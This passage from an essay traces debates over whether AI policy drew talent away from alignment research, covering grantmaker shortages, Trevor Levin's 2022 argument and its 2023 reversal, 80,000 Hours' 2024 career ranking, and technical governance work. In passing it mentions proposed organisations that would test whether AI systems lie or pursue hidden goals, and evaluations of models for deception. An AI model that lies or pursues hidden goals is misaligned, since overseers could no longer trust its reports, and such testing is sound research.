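A simpler explanation for the years of low technical funding is that hardly anyone was available to give the money out. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical safety research. Cotra had started making grants in November 2022, the month the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and spent the first few months on applicants who had been counting on FTX money. Cotra then delayed inviting open applications, because one person could not have read them all.

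The governance team was also short of staff, so the shortage of grantmakers was not limited to alignment. Peter Favaloro, who later built up a new technical team, agreed that a lack of grantmakers had held technical funding back. He added that when Open Philanthropy tried to find out what it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. This may have been because few researchers were able to lead one, in which case more grantmakers would have helped only a little.

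By 2026 the shortage was still severe. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide were making AI safety grants. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts about 30 at Coefficient Giving alone, which fits Hazell's range. Coefficient Giving's technical team had tripled in a year, and its spending rose steeply over the same period. The extra staff probably contributed a good deal to that rise, but they weren't the only cause. Coefficient Giving's leaders had also come to expect powerful AI sooner, and they had cut the approvals for a typical grant to one person besides the investigator.

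Muehlhauser's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) argues that each new hire would move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire the money would usually go unspent for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander was not persuaded. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving couldn't do what another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, does, which is to use part-time evaluators who decide within a month or two.

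Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation may have a funding gap because it wants other donors, because the extra spending would fall below the funder's bar, or because nobody has had time to look at it again. He also expected most of his team's new staff time to go into working out what was missing and finding founders, which takes much longer than judging applications. The last point seems right to me. The others partly support Alexander's case, since a funder with more money than time could lower its bar for groups it already trusts.

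Funding was also available for policy work. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* that his team had searched for years for right-of-centre groups working on catastrophic AI risk. Millions of dollars were available, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had found only a few groups that met its bar. Good Ventures had declined to fund some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, but other donors were willing. If money alone could draw people into policy, these jobs should have been easier to fill.

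Under the staffing explanation, Open Philanthropy did not deliberately underfund alignment research, but a young researcher who could not get a research grant in 2023 and took a funded post in Washington still moved for lack of money. Technical grantmaking also needs people who can judge alignment research, and some of them could be doing that research instead.

### Prestige

Some people suspect that policy attracted recruits partly because of its prestige, and Levin discussed status in career choice when he argued for technical research. The suspicion is plausible because a job in the Senate or at the Pentagon is easier to explain to one's parents than a job at a small alignment non-profit in Berkeley may be.

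Funders clearly cared about reputation in Washington. Open Philanthropy checked with defence and intelligence leaders that they respected Matheny, and made his leadership a large part of its case for CSET. But policy advisers need officials' respect to do their job, so the impressive credentials of the people policy groups hire are weak evidence of whether those people came for the prestige.

Within AI safety, research may carry more prestige than policy work. An April 2026 review of hiring in the field argued that it rewards researchers above everyone else, including the people who run its organisations. Founders and directors take on more risk and responsibility for little extra reward, and most organisers of university AI safety groups still hope to become researchers. If this account is right, an ambitious student who wanted the admiration of others worried about AI would have chosen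 research.

That is the impression of one person who had then spent four months in the field and offered no statistics. The complaint is mainly about managers and support staff, not people in policy. According to the review, "research" in its sources may also sometimes include legal and policy research, so a respected policy scholar could be among those who benefit.

Funders have used prestige to recruit for alignment too. Open Philanthropy hoped that its partnership with OpenAI would make safety research look more legitimate, and a doctoral fellowship that accepted about one applicant in eighty was itself prestigious. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Tsimerman has won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Coefficient Giving made the decision 12 days after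 the first conversation.

Nobody appears to have asked people with offers from both fields how much prestige swayed them. The effect would be hard to measure even with a direct survey, because few people admit to choosing a job for its status, and a Senate post also offers influence and a salary.

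## 2022–2023: the argument that too few people tried alignment research, and the replies

Before 2022, people seem to have voiced the worry about policy and alignment mostly in conversation, and the surviving accounts are second-hand. In the comments on *Even more early-career EAs should try AI safety technical research*, Trevor Levin recalled a question-and-answer session for young people interested in policy. The speaker, whom he described only as a "MIRI-type figure", was very sceptical of policy work. A student asked whether somebody would have to make AI companies use a solution to the alignment problem once researchers found one. The speaker thought not, because the leading companies wanted to build an aligned system and did not want to die. If researchers could show them how, and prove that it worked, the speaker expected the companies to say thanks and do it that way. Another commenter,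 who worked in policy, had come across similar scepticism among MIRI staff.

The speaker was talking about what policy could achieve, and only by implication about where people should work. If companies would adopt a solution without any pressure, finding one is nearly all of the difficulty, and a clever student should work on that rather than go to Washington. But we have no names or dates for these conversations, and we can't tell from them how many alignment researchers thought this way or whether any of them talked a particular person out of policy.

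### Levin's argument

Levin published his post on 30 June 2022. He was an unlikely author because he was spending that summer at the Center for the Governance of AI and planned a career in governance.

Levin first estimated that only 100 to 200 people did technical AI safety research full time, and he expected fewer than 1,000 within a few years. He based this on older estimates, a survey of effective altruists and the number of people who helped teach an online course. He also looked at a conference in Boston where 89 of about 970 attendees had listed technical AI safety as an area of expertise. He checked the first five in alphabetical order and found four undergraduates and a doctoral student.

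A commenter called Gavin objected that his own count, two years old and very incomplete, had already reached 300. Levin checked it and found that Gavin had counted 34 people at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Levin could find a safety research group of four, and 40 at MIRI, whose website listed nine research staff. Gavin explained that he had relied partly on what well-connected people told him about MIRI and had expected the Future of Humanity Institute to grow. Someone else pointed out that about half the people in his total worked on strategy and policy. Gavin's new guess was 350 full-time equivalents, though he didn't want anyone to treat it as authoritative. Levin's argument doesn't depend much on whether the number was 100 or 350, because either is small for a problem that he thought might decide whether humanity survives.

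Levin argued that people can't know whether they would be very good at alignment research until they try it. He thought that those who do well in policy or philosophy tend to be careful thinkers with at least some chance of doing well in alignment too. He also argued that careers differ enormously in how much good they do, so people should rank careers by how much good they would do if they turned out to be very good at each, start at the top, and move down only on good evidence of a poor fit. He ranked alignment research first. He thought policy, recruitment and operations could all matter a great deal, but wrote that their impact was "predicated on the technical researchers, at some point, solving the problems".

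He concluded that most effective altruists early in their careers should try alignment research for a few months. He was about 90% confident that more people should be planning to try it than were at the time, and about 70% confident that more than half should try it.

He had a modest trial in mind. A student might take a course, read some papers and write up existing research in plainer language, and anyone who was bored and miserable could stop. In an appendix, Aaron Scher suggested spending six hours on an open problem in alignment, and said that if those were among the worst six hours of someone's week, the field might not be for them.

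Levin also considered a person who could add 0.1% to the world's policy and philosophy work, adjusted for quality, but only 0.01% to its alignment research. Alignment would still be the better choice for that person if alignment research as a whole were more than ten times as valuable as policy and philosophy work. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends entirely on alignment research being that much more valuable, which Levin offered as a hypothetical and did not try to establish.

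### Why students settled for policy

Levin tried to explain why so few effective altruists were doing alignment research if it was so valuable. He thought the people who did it were unusually visible within the movement, so everyone else overestimated how many there were. A student would conclude that these researchers were far cleverer and decide that "at least I can hang in policy and philosophy discussions". Levin thought the researchers sometimes only seemed cleverer because they knew a vocabulary the student could have picked up in a couple of weeks. He believed that high-achieving students choose careers largely for social and emotional reasons and prefer to spend time on whatever they already do well compared with the people around them.

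He applied the same standard to himself. He had gone into policy because it interested him, because he wrote and spoke well, and because he was a US citizen. He now thought these reasons had not justified skipping the trial, although quick promotion in a competitive policy job would have.

Levin relied on what he had seen around him, including in groups whose members agreed that AI was the most important problem and had plenty of mathematical ability. He offered no survey of students who had chosen policy. His explanation also shifts some of the responsibility away from advisers who recommended policy, since a student who gives up on alignment because of brilliant friends may end up in policy without that recommendation. Better career advice might still have kept that student in alignment research.

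Several commenters doubted that the problem was a lack of people willing to try. One had heard that more than 800 people applied for 40 places on Redwood Research's training course in machine learning for alignment, and wondered whether a surge of researchers was coming. Another replied that many people were vaguely considering alignment work but not many were doing it, and Levin said this summed up his whole post. That may be right, but 20 applicants per place also suggests that many people had gone beyond vague consideration. A third commenter, Linch, argued that so few people were working on the long-term future that every problem in it would look understaffed.

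Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours questioned Levin's estimate of how much impact people lose by delaying a policy career. Levin had assumed that powerful AI was about 20 years away and that a policy career would bring four promotions by then, each roughly tripling a person's influence. On those assumptions, a year's delay would reduce the career's total impact by 10–20%. Todd thought this ignored the real chance that AI would take longer, in which case the person would still have their most influential years ahead. He instead assumed a 5% chance of powerful AI each year and productivity that grew 30% a year up to a ceiling, and estimated a loss of 6.6%. A three-month trial would lose roughly a quarter as much, or 2.5–5% on Levin's figures and under 2% on Todd's. That loss is worth accepting if the trial has even a modest chance of revealing a much better career.

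### 300 researchers and 100,000

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had once assumed that plenty of people were working on AI safety, estimated that there were only about 300 alignment researchers, counting generously. Some 30,000 people had attended a single machine-learning conference in 2021, and he thought it plausible that 100,000 or more researchers worldwide were working on machine learning, or about 300 for every alignment researcher. By his count, about seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 people worked on aligning systems more capable than humans.

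The ratio is rough because the 100,000 includes anyone in machine learning, whether or not their work brings dangerous systems closer. Linch had used 30,000 for people trying to advance AI capabilities, which would make the ratio 100 to one and still leave alignment research tiny by comparison.

Aschenbrenner's figures do little to support the complaint about policy, though. He wanted the best machine-learning researchers to move into alignment, backed by projects costing billions of dollars. There were tens of thousands of them to recruit from, but hardly any policy workers. If applied AI policy had numbered 75 people and all of them had become alignment researchers, his ratio would have fallen from 333 to one to about 267 to one.

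He also wrote that OpenAI would have loved to hire more alignment researchers but could not find many great ones. This could be true even though 800 people applied for 40 training places, if the field had many beginners and few people able to lead research. Richard Ngo, in *AGI safety career advice* (2023), described alignment as "mentorship-constrained" and said that most of the best researchers and mentors were not yet working on it. Alignment might then lose very little in the short run when a beginner went into policy instead, because nobody would have had time to train them. If an experienced researcher left, the field would lose both their work and the students they would have trained.

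### Was policy any less neglected?

The objections that most changed Levin's mind came from a commenter posting as Locke_USA, who had worked in policy for more than three years. Locke's gut estimate was that at most a few dozen people were doing relevant, high-quality work on AI policy. Locke was not convinced that becoming the 200th alignment researcher was better than becoming the 25th person in applied AI policy for someone who could do either job.

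By Levin's arithmetic, these numbers mean that the 25th person in applied policy makes up 4% of that field, while the 200th person in alignment research makes up 0.5%. If newcomers are about as good as the people already there, alignment research as a whole would have to be more than eight times as valuable as applied policy to be the better choice. Someone who thought it ten times as valuable would still narrowly choose alignment.

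Locke was not confident in the figure of 25, which left out people who wrote about AI strategy in general terms without aiming to influence a government. A broader definition would give a higher number, but Locke would have been very sceptical of any list longer than 75. At 75, a newcomer would add 1.3% to policy, and alignment would need to be only about 2.7 times as valuable.

Locke also disputed how much people would give up by trying alignment research. Levin had written that most policy professionals should learn the technical field in some depth, but Locke thought perhaps a quarter of them should spend significant time on it. In three years, Locke had never needed to tell useful safety research from useless research in person, and would have asked three to five trusted people if it had come up. Locke already had more than three times as much directly relevant reading each week as there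 was time for. In Locke's view, a computer science degree might help a policy career, but three months of private study would not, and could even hurt if it left an odd gap on a CV.

Levin answered that people in policy still need enough knowledge to judge which experts to trust. He added that it is easier to switch from technical work to policy than the other way round. That is a good reason for undecided students to start on the technical side, but it doesn't help someone who has already spent three years learning how Congress works.

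Their deepest disagreement was over whether policy depends on alignment research. Levin thought it very unlikely that policy would permanently stop anyone from building AI as capable as humans, so somebody would eventually have to solve alignment. Locke replied that alignment research also depends on policy, because companies and governments must adopt the solution, and in the history of nuclear weapons, available safety measures had taken decades to come into use. During an international crisis, a government might take over the technology and race ahead without the safety measures. Some dangers, such as people deliberately using AI to cause harm, would remain even if every system did exactly what its operator wanted.

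Levin thought companies like OpenAI and DeepMind would be far easier to persuade than a military bureaucracy, but he came to agree that he had probably relied too heavily on the MIRI speaker's picture of how things would go.

If success requires both a solution and its adoption, the phrase "predicated on" doesn't settle which field should get the next recruit. As an invented example, if researchers have a 10% chance of solving alignment and there is a 50% chance that everyone who matters adopts the solution, the overall chance of success is 5%. Raising the first chance by one percentage point increases the total to 5.5%, while raising the second by one point increases it to 5.1%. Alignment research therefore looks five times as good if a recruit can raise either chance by the same amount. But if an extra policy worker can raise the chance of adoption by ten points for every point that an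 extra researcher adds to the chance of a solution, policy looks twice as good. The main question is therefore how much difference one more person makes in each field, and neither Levin nor Locke had much evidence about that.

Levin edited the post within days, striking through the old wording. He changed "most" early-career effective altruists to "the plurality" and withdrew the claim that people aiming for applied policy research or government influence should spend months on technical training. He added that being great at other neglected research, at management or at influencing key decisions could outweigh the case for alignment, and said he did not want to convince "the next great EA policy researcher" that they were useless. He kept the rule about starting at the top of the list.

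### Do only exceptional researchers matter?

Levin reported a disagreement among alignment researchers that could make the worry moot. Some thought the field needed a handful of people on the level of the great mathematician John von Neumann, and that merely brilliant people would get in the way and should work on governance or something else. Others, including people at Redwood Research and Anthropic, thought merely brilliant people could do a lot of useful engineering and experiments.

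On the first view, recruiting for policy harms alignment research only if it draws away one of the handful. Levin thought the second view was likely enough to justify a trial, and that some people had the necessary ability without knowing it. One commenter added that winning a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad doesn't reliably predict who will be a good safety researcher. Another asked whether anyone had studied how much solving past scientific problems had depended on a few geniuses, but nobody in the discussion knew of such a study.

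In November 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez used a milder version of the first view to argue for moving people out of alignment research, in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Until a few months earlier, they had told nearly every technical person they met to work on the core problems of alignment. Now they wanted 40–60% of alignment researchers to work on "buying time", which meant slowing the arrival of dangerous systems, mainly by persuading AI companies of the risks. They thought about 20% were doing this already. Some of the work was technical, such as building tests for dangerous behaviour or showing that a problem theorists had predicted occurred in existing models. If there were about 300 alignment researchers, the proposal would have moved another 60 to 120 of them, more than the number of people Locke thought worked in applied AI policy.

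Larsen and colleagues thought it plausible that the best alignment researchers were more than 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median one. A median researcher who helps delay dangerous AI by a year gives the best researchers another year to work, which they thought was worth much more than a year of the median researcher's own work.

A distribution that unequal makes headcounts a poor guide to what alignment loses. Suppose one researcher in a field of 100 does as much as 50 ordinary colleagues. If a researcher chosen at random leaves, there is a 99% chance that the field loses one ordinary researcher's work and a 1% chance that it loses a third of its output. Larsen and colleagues believed that six to twelve months of trying was often enough to tell who might be among the best. If so, alignment loses little when people go into policy after such a trial, and the greater concern is people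 who never tried, which is close to what Levin had said.

Linch replied with a rough calculation. About 300 people were working on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, so a typical person who joined the alignment researchers would add 1/300 to their work, while offsetting one capabilities researcher would reduce capabilities work by 1/30,000. Switching from alignment research to buying time would therefore be justified only for someone about 100 times better at buying time. This assumes that each person who switches offsets only one researcher's work. A test that convinced a large company to postpone a release would offset the work of hundreds, though in 2022 nobody knew whether a test could do that.

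Larsen and colleagues admitted that they had less experience of the governance community and had thought even less about government. So their argument is a stronger case for moving people into persuasion and testing than into government.

### Different people for different work

Another reply was that policy and alignment mostly need different people, so recruiting for one takes little from the other. Carrick Flynn had made an early version of this argument in 2017 in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, a post Flynn later marked as no longer endorsed. Flynn had handled recruitment at the Future of Humanity Institute for over a year and thought AI strategy most needed people who could bring order to confused questions. This seemed to Flynn to be an aptitude that people with other talents did not necessarily have, and the only good way to spot it was to see whether someone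 had done it before. Flynn also wanted experts on Chinese politics, international relations and law.

Flynn's experts would mostly have been poor recruits for alignment, but this is less clear for the people who could untangle confused questions. Larsen and colleagues listed abstract thinking, the ability to work with little structure and a tolerance for long confusion among the skills that alignment research especially needs, and these describe the person Flynn was looking for fairly well. Their list for buying time included communication, experimental design and experience of ordinary machine-learning research. But an alignment team also needs people who can run experiments, so the two lists don't separate people as clearly as the argument requires.

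Ngo attributed the difference more to fit than to fixed types of people. He thought the gap between being great and being mediocre at a job was bigger than most other differences between jobs in AI safety. In his view, people could start research in deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind today's AI systems, with first-year university mathematics and decent programming, while alignment theory seemed to need exceptional mathematical skill. For governance research, he advised picking one neglected topic and becoming an expert on it. He listed about two dozen, including how to track computer chips around the world and how the US government audits technology companies. Someone with the skills to work on chip tracking might well have been useful to an alignment team, and such overlap became more important as technical AI governance grew.

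Levin recommended the guide *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* to readers who wanted to try alignment research. Even that guide warns near the start that alignment might not be the best choice for them, and mentions strategy, governance and policy as alternatives.

The argument that policy and alignment research draw on different people does not apply to someone with both sets of skills. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the invented example of Allison, who has a doctorate in machine learning and a background in policy. Knowing that most policy workers could not do alignment research does not help her choose between the two. As in the 80,000 Hours example of Carlie and Dave, the answer depends on who else is available for each job.

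In *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at*, an effective altruist who hired for the movement's main umbrella organisation wrote that the theory of comparative advantage misleads people more often than it helps them. The post advised candidates to apply and let the employer decide, since the employer can see the other applicants. One reader who took this to heart was a software engineer who had had little luck with engineering jobs at effective altruist organisations but kept winning small prizes for writing. Allison could find her comparative advantage in much the same way, by applying to an alignment team and a think tank and seeing who made an offer. Levin's students never got that information, because they compared themselves with their friends and ruled themselves out.

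There was also an objection to the idea that everyone should start at the top of the same list. Gavin, in *We can do better than argmax*, argued in October 2022 that a community which sends everyone to its favourite option soon runs short of mentors and support staff, and never learns whether another option was better. He suggested spreading people out with a formula called softmax. If each option *i* has an estimated value *v*, its share of people is

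share of *i* = exp(*v*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ the sum of exp(*v* / *T*) over all the options

where *T*, the "temperature", is high when the estimates are very uncertain and falls as people learn more. Suppose alignment scores 2 and policy scores 1. At a temperature of 1, alignment gets 73 people out of 100. At 5 it gets 55, and at 0.2 it gets 99. Some people should therefore work on policy even if everyone agrees that alignment is better, and the less sure they are, the more of them should do so.

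The formula alone cannot determine whether the actual split was right, because that depends on the scores and the temperature. On AI as a whole, one commenter thought too few effective altruists went into it, partly because some of the most capable became grantmakers or philosophers. Another thought too many did, and that other causes were stagnating as a result. Gavin believed the movement had already made AI its highest-status career, and reported that some people had lost years by switching whenever the favourite option changed.

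### Levin changes his mind

On 27 May 2023, eleven months after publishing the post, Levin announced that he no longer endorsed its conclusion. He now thought that most early-career effective altruists should try to contribute to AI governance, through research, policy work, advocacy or something else. He made exceptions for people with outstanding talent for alignment research or a very strong fit for another career.

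His reasons were that governance looked more tractable than he had thought, meaning extra effort would achieve more, and that alignment research looked less tractable. He did not say what had changed his view of either. He stood by much of the reasoning, especially the rule that people should start with the most important work and give it up only for good reasons of personal fit.

So the rule stayed the same, but its recommendation reversed. This is a weakness in the 2022 argument, because under the rule, nearly everyone should try whichever career ranks first, and a fairly small change in two uncertain estimates can swap the top two. For example, most people should try alignment research if it is worth 1.1 times as much as governance, but governance if alignment research is worth 0.9 times as much.

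In July 2023, a commenter noted that Levin had proposed a large shift in what a whole community did and then changed his mind within a year, and asked whether this showed the kind of uncertainty that calls for spreading people out. Levin said it had not changed his view much. He argued that following his old advice would have been a better use of time than almost anything except AI governance, even for people who later went into governance. He added that many technical projects would have been more useful than the median governance project.

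That answer is reasonable for people who spent three months on a course, but less comforting for anyone who started a doctorate. It also means Levin's later position gives only limited support to either side. He thought most people should lean towards governance, but not that a typical governance job was better than a good alignment project.

In 2022, Levin thought a capable person who chose policy without trying alignment was probably making a mistake. A year later he thought the same choice was a good default, so alignment's loss of such a person would no longer imply a mistake. Some people complained that alignment was getting too much effort. *Safety concerned EAs should prioritize AI governance over alignment*, for example, argues that effective altruists should shift effort from alignment to campaigning for regulation, because much alignment research also makes AI more capable, and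 because outsiders can contribute less without access to the most advanced models. The post concedes that effective altruists tend to be good with technology, which is an advantage in alignment work.

### An illustrative calculation

Nobody in these exchanges tried to estimate how many researchers alignment had lost. The following calculation is only an illustration, with invented numbers, but it shows which facts would matter:

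researchers lost = people entering policy × share moved by advice × share of those who could and would otherwise have done alignment research × chance of a place that no equal candidate would have filled

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| People entering AI policy | 100 | 100 |
| Share moved by advice | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Share of those who could and would otherwise have done alignment research | 0.2 | 0.5 |
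| Chance of a place that no equal candidate would have filled | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| Researchers lost | 1.5 | 24 |

"Moved by advice" means that the person would not have gone into policy without the advice. The students Levin described would not count, because they drifted into policy after comparing themselves with their friends. Ajeya Cotra found that 80,000 Hours had overstated its influence by about a factor of two, which is a reason to be careful with the higher figure.

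The next share counts only people who had both the ability and the intention to do alignment research, so it excludes keen students who would have failed at it. The four moves towards policy in the 80,000 Hours reviews of 2018 are weak evidence for the low figure, since none of those people seems to have been planning to do alignment research. The share was probably higher among computer science graduates who had learned about AI safety through a university group.

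The last factor is the hardest to judge. The 800 applicants for Redwood's course suggest that somebody else would usually have taken a beginner's place. But if OpenAI really had vacancies it could not fill, nobody equally good was available to replace a researcher who qualified for one. Later interviews with employers about hiring give more direct evidence on this.

Each factor differs by only two to about three times between the two cases, but together they make the high result 16 times the low one. Raising the last factor alone to 0.8 in the low case would increase the loss from 1.5 researchers to 4.8. The number of entrants matters just as much. If Locke was right that only about 25 people worked in applied AI policy in 2022, and all of them had entered in this way, the loss would have been between 0.4 and 6, and six would have been noticeable compared with Levin's 100 to 200 researchers.

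The calculation also assumes that all researchers are equally valuable and that each replacement is either perfect or useless. If the next candidate would have been 70% as good, alignment loses 0.3 of a researcher, not a whole one. If one of the people lost would have been worth 50 ordinary researchers, even the low case could be serious. The calculation also leaves out people the same advisers moved into alignment.

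Even an accurate count of lost researchers would not show that the advice was a mistake, because the people who followed it did policy work instead. In the high case, the advice moved 60 people into policy and alignment lost 24 researchers. The exchange was worthwhile if each policy worker did at least 0.4 times as much good as a researcher would have. In the low case, it moved 30 people and alignment lost 1.5 researchers, so each policy worker had to do only 0.05 times as much.

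Under Levin's hypothetical ratio, one researcher does as much good as ten policy workers. The high case is then a clear loss, since the 60 policy workers are worth only six researchers. The low case is still a gain, because the 30 policy workers are worth three researchers, twice as many as alignment lost. Someone who valued alignment research far more highly than policy work could therefore have supported policy recruitment if they believed that few of the recruits would otherwise have become researchers.

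These comparisons overstate the case for policy in one respect, because other candidates might have filled some of the policy posts just as well. If that was true of half the posts, each policy worker in the other half would have to do twice as much good to make up for the loss, or 0.8 times as much as a researcher in the high case and 0.1 times as much in the low case. The low case would then break even if a researcher did ten times as much good as a policy worker.

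## 2023–2026: career advice turns towards policy, including for technical people

Levin reversed his advice in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot soon after it, had made politicians much more interested in regulating AI. Before then, people who went into AI policy had mostly researched early ideas, because very few jobs dealt with the most important problems.

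Some of them turned out to be well placed. Researchers at CSET had been studying export controls and cybersecurity since 2019, when most policymakers were not thinking about AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, they were ready when the government needed expertise, and they testified to Congress about how useful hardware controls might be. Flynn's 2017 advice to build skills and wait for an opening had worked, at least for this group.

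Career advice changed more slowly. In *How to pursue a career in AI governance and coordination* (2023), 80,000 Hours hoped that the new attention would create opportunities but warned that there was "no roadmap". Few proposals were concrete enough for a government to adopt, and 80,000 Hours knew of few openings in advocacy or outside auditing of AI systems. It mostly told readers to prepare for jobs that might exist later.

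By the summer of 2024, governments had held international summits on AI, President Biden had signed an executive order on it, and the European Union had passed its AI Act. The US had begun restricting exports of AI chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release, so not all of the policy activity was a response to ChatGPT. In the last week of August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI, which the governor later vetoed.

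Measures like these create work for technical people. Biden's order required federal agencies to produce guidance on testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks, but left them to work out what an adequate test would be.

### The August 2024 ranking

The week that SB 1047 passed, 80,000 Hours moved AI governance and policy to the top of its list of careers, and technical safety research dropped from first to second. *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* explains the decision and adds that technical research was still extremely valuable and would easily be the best option for many people suited to it.

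80,000 Hours gave nine reasons, several of them about recent changes. Policy jobs had multiplied, governments seemed readier to act, and AI companies were opposing rules meant to reduce risk, so supporters of those rules might need more help. Policy roles inside AI companies also seemed more important than before. Policy was still the less developed of the two fields.

Other reasons would have applied almost as well in 2017. Policy can address dangers that alignment research does not, such as a government using obedient AI systems to stay in power indefinitely. 80,000 Hours thought it plausible, though highly uncertain, that such dangers made up most of the possible bad outcomes. Policy could also give alignment researchers more time, and it would probably take government rules to make companies consistently use what the researchers discovered. Locke had made the last point to Levin two years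 earlier. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that the idea was not new, but now found it more plausible and more feasible to act on.

80,000 Hours gave as one reason in policy's favour that it knew of "many people with technical talent and track records" who had chosen governance because they thought they could make a bigger difference there. Anyone worried about alignment research could read this as confirmation that policy was attracting the people alignment needed. But 80,000 Hours did not say how many people it meant, or how many of them had come from alignment research rather than ordinary software jobs.

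Their choices are also weaker evidence for the ranking than they seem. Experienced people probably know something about where they are useful, but many of them had presumably heard the same arguments from the same small community, including from 80,000 Hours.

80,000 Hours did not say how far apart it thought the two careers were. Part of the change may have been in what the work was called, because the first reason it listed was growing excitement about technical AI governance. An engineer who followed the new ranking into a job testing models for dangerous abilities might do much the same work as one who had followed the old ranking.

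The announcement linked to *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See* (2023), by Julian Hazell of Open Philanthropy, and a footnote to the link disclosed that Open Philanthropy was 80,000 Hours' largest funder. Hazell pointed readers to a programme that could fund a degree, an unpaid internship or a period of exploring a new career. A programmer tempted by the new ranking could therefore go straight from 80,000 Hours' website to a possible grant. However, Open Philanthropy also paid for alignment research, and there is no sign that it asked for the change.

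### Technical AI governance

The American chip rules show why policy needs engineers. In October 2022, the US restricted exports of chips above a certain performance threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Technical governance* describes how, within months, Nvidia had a new product for Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold. Another loophole let companies use restricted chips remotely, through the cloud. The House of Representatives voted to close it in January 2026, by 369 to 22. Politicians largely agreed on the goal, but to achieve it they needed people who could foresee how a chip designer would get round the wording.

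Politicians may also misunderstand the technology itself. In a forum post urging technical people to enter policy, one writer told a second-hand story about an influential policymaker who did not know that people can retrain an existing AI model with a small fraction of the computing power it took to build. Learning this fairly basic fact apparently led the policymaker to favour restricting the open release of some models.

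*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) arranges the field in a grid of the abilities regulators need and the parts of AI systems they might want to influence. One of these abilities is turning a legal requirement or an ethical principle into a technical standard or procedure. The paper leaves out companies' internal processes because most of the difficulties there are not technical. Much of the work is in model evaluations, rules on computing power, and information security.

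A model evaluation might check whether an AI system could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center tested new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before their release, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. Evaluators need to know how to program, how language models respond to different instructions and further training, and how to design sound experiments. Someone also has to decide which dangers to test for, and what evidence would justify building a more powerful model after a worrying test result. People working in AI governance wanted recruits with a strong understanding of alignment to make these decisions.

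Compute governance, or rules on computing power, relies on the most capable models needing large numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to count and track than software. If two countries agreed to stop training more powerful models, each would want to check that the other's data centres were only running existing ones. Tom Milton, who runs the British hardware lab Amodo Design, described a prototype for this to 80,000 Hours in 2026. A separate server repeats the data centre's calculations and checks that the agreed model accounts for all the traffic on its network. Compute governance needs chip designers, electrical engineers and cryptographers. Milton estimated that only about 50 engineers worldwide worked on this kind of verification.

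Information security protects AI models from theft. A trained model consists largely of a file of numbers, called its weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the model. A ban on exporting a dangerous model would achieve little if a foreign intelligence service could steal it. This work needs security engineers who are used to thinking like attackers, and people who know how to guard buildings and vet staff.

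### Recruiting the same people

Technical AI governance weakens the argument that policy and alignment need different people, though much more for some jobs than for others. The overlap is greatest in evaluations. 80,000 Hours says that technical governance research "requires many of the same skills as AI safety research". In 2026 Muehlhauser said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he wanted someone to start an organisation to test whether AI systems are prone to lying or pursuing hidden goals, and another to track whether people can still understand the systems' reasoning. Whoever funded them, these organisations would need to hire people who could do alignment research.

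An alignment team would have less use for most chip designers or security specialists. 80,000 Hours' career list has separate entries for AI hardware, AI security, technical safety research and governance. Verification work, with its 50 or so engineers, probably drew very little talent away from alignment research, and adding another 50 might not draw much either.

The old reply also holds up fairly well for ordinary government jobs. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide to national security careers says that many roles need less technical skill than people might expect, and that social skills, clear writing and the ability to brief busy people often matter more. But technical experience helps even here. 80,000 Hours' guide to the US government says that work in industry or technical research is often more valuable than a generic policy background. It also suggests technical governance to people who are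 put off by Washington's emphasis on networking and status.

How much alignment loses depends partly on how good these recruits are. People with fairly modest credentials, such as a bachelor's degree in computer science, often find their knowledge highly valued in Washington. By contrast, 80,000 Hours still uses admission to a top-ten doctoral programme in machine learning as a sign that somebody could eventually lead technical safety research. Alignment research would lose little if policy mainly hired people well below that standard.

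But alignment teams also employ engineers who do not lead projects, and 80,000 Hours tells strong software engineers that they could apply for such jobs right away, even without a background in machine learning. The two fields compete most directly for these engineers. Alignment pays better, at least at the leading companies, where technical staff earn much more than they would in government or at a think tank. The gap widens with seniority, so an experienced engineer who leaves a company's safety team for a think tank probably takes a large pay cut.

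After a series of departures from OpenAI, one forum writer argued that staff at AI companies should seriously consider leaving to work on government policy. The writer's reasoning was that governments were still unsure what to do about AI, whereas competition left the companies little room to change. The writer wanted everyone on the companies' governance teams, and many of their technical researchers, to spend at least two hours thinking about other jobs.

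Another member replied that if everyone took this advice, almost nobody serious about safety would be left at the companies. The writer acknowledged the danger but expected higher pay, faster work and less bureaucracy to keep too many people there anyway. Neither discussed who would take over the research or train newcomers.

The growth of technical governance is a reason to raise the earlier illustrative estimate of the share of policy recruits who could and would otherwise have done alignment research. Even the low figure of 0.2 may be too high for people hired to speak to senators, but the high figure of 0.5 could be too low for people hired to test models for deception. However, alignment researchers also need good tests for deception to find out whether their methods work, so the tests would offset some of the lost talent.

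### The complaint that policy was neglected

While some people worried that alignment research was losing talent, others thought alignment research was taking too many people. The June 2024 post that urged effective altruists to put governance ahead of alignment made this complaint. Its author also pointed out that a company might ignore an independent researcher's method for making AI safer because using it would take time and effort, and recommended joining PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI.

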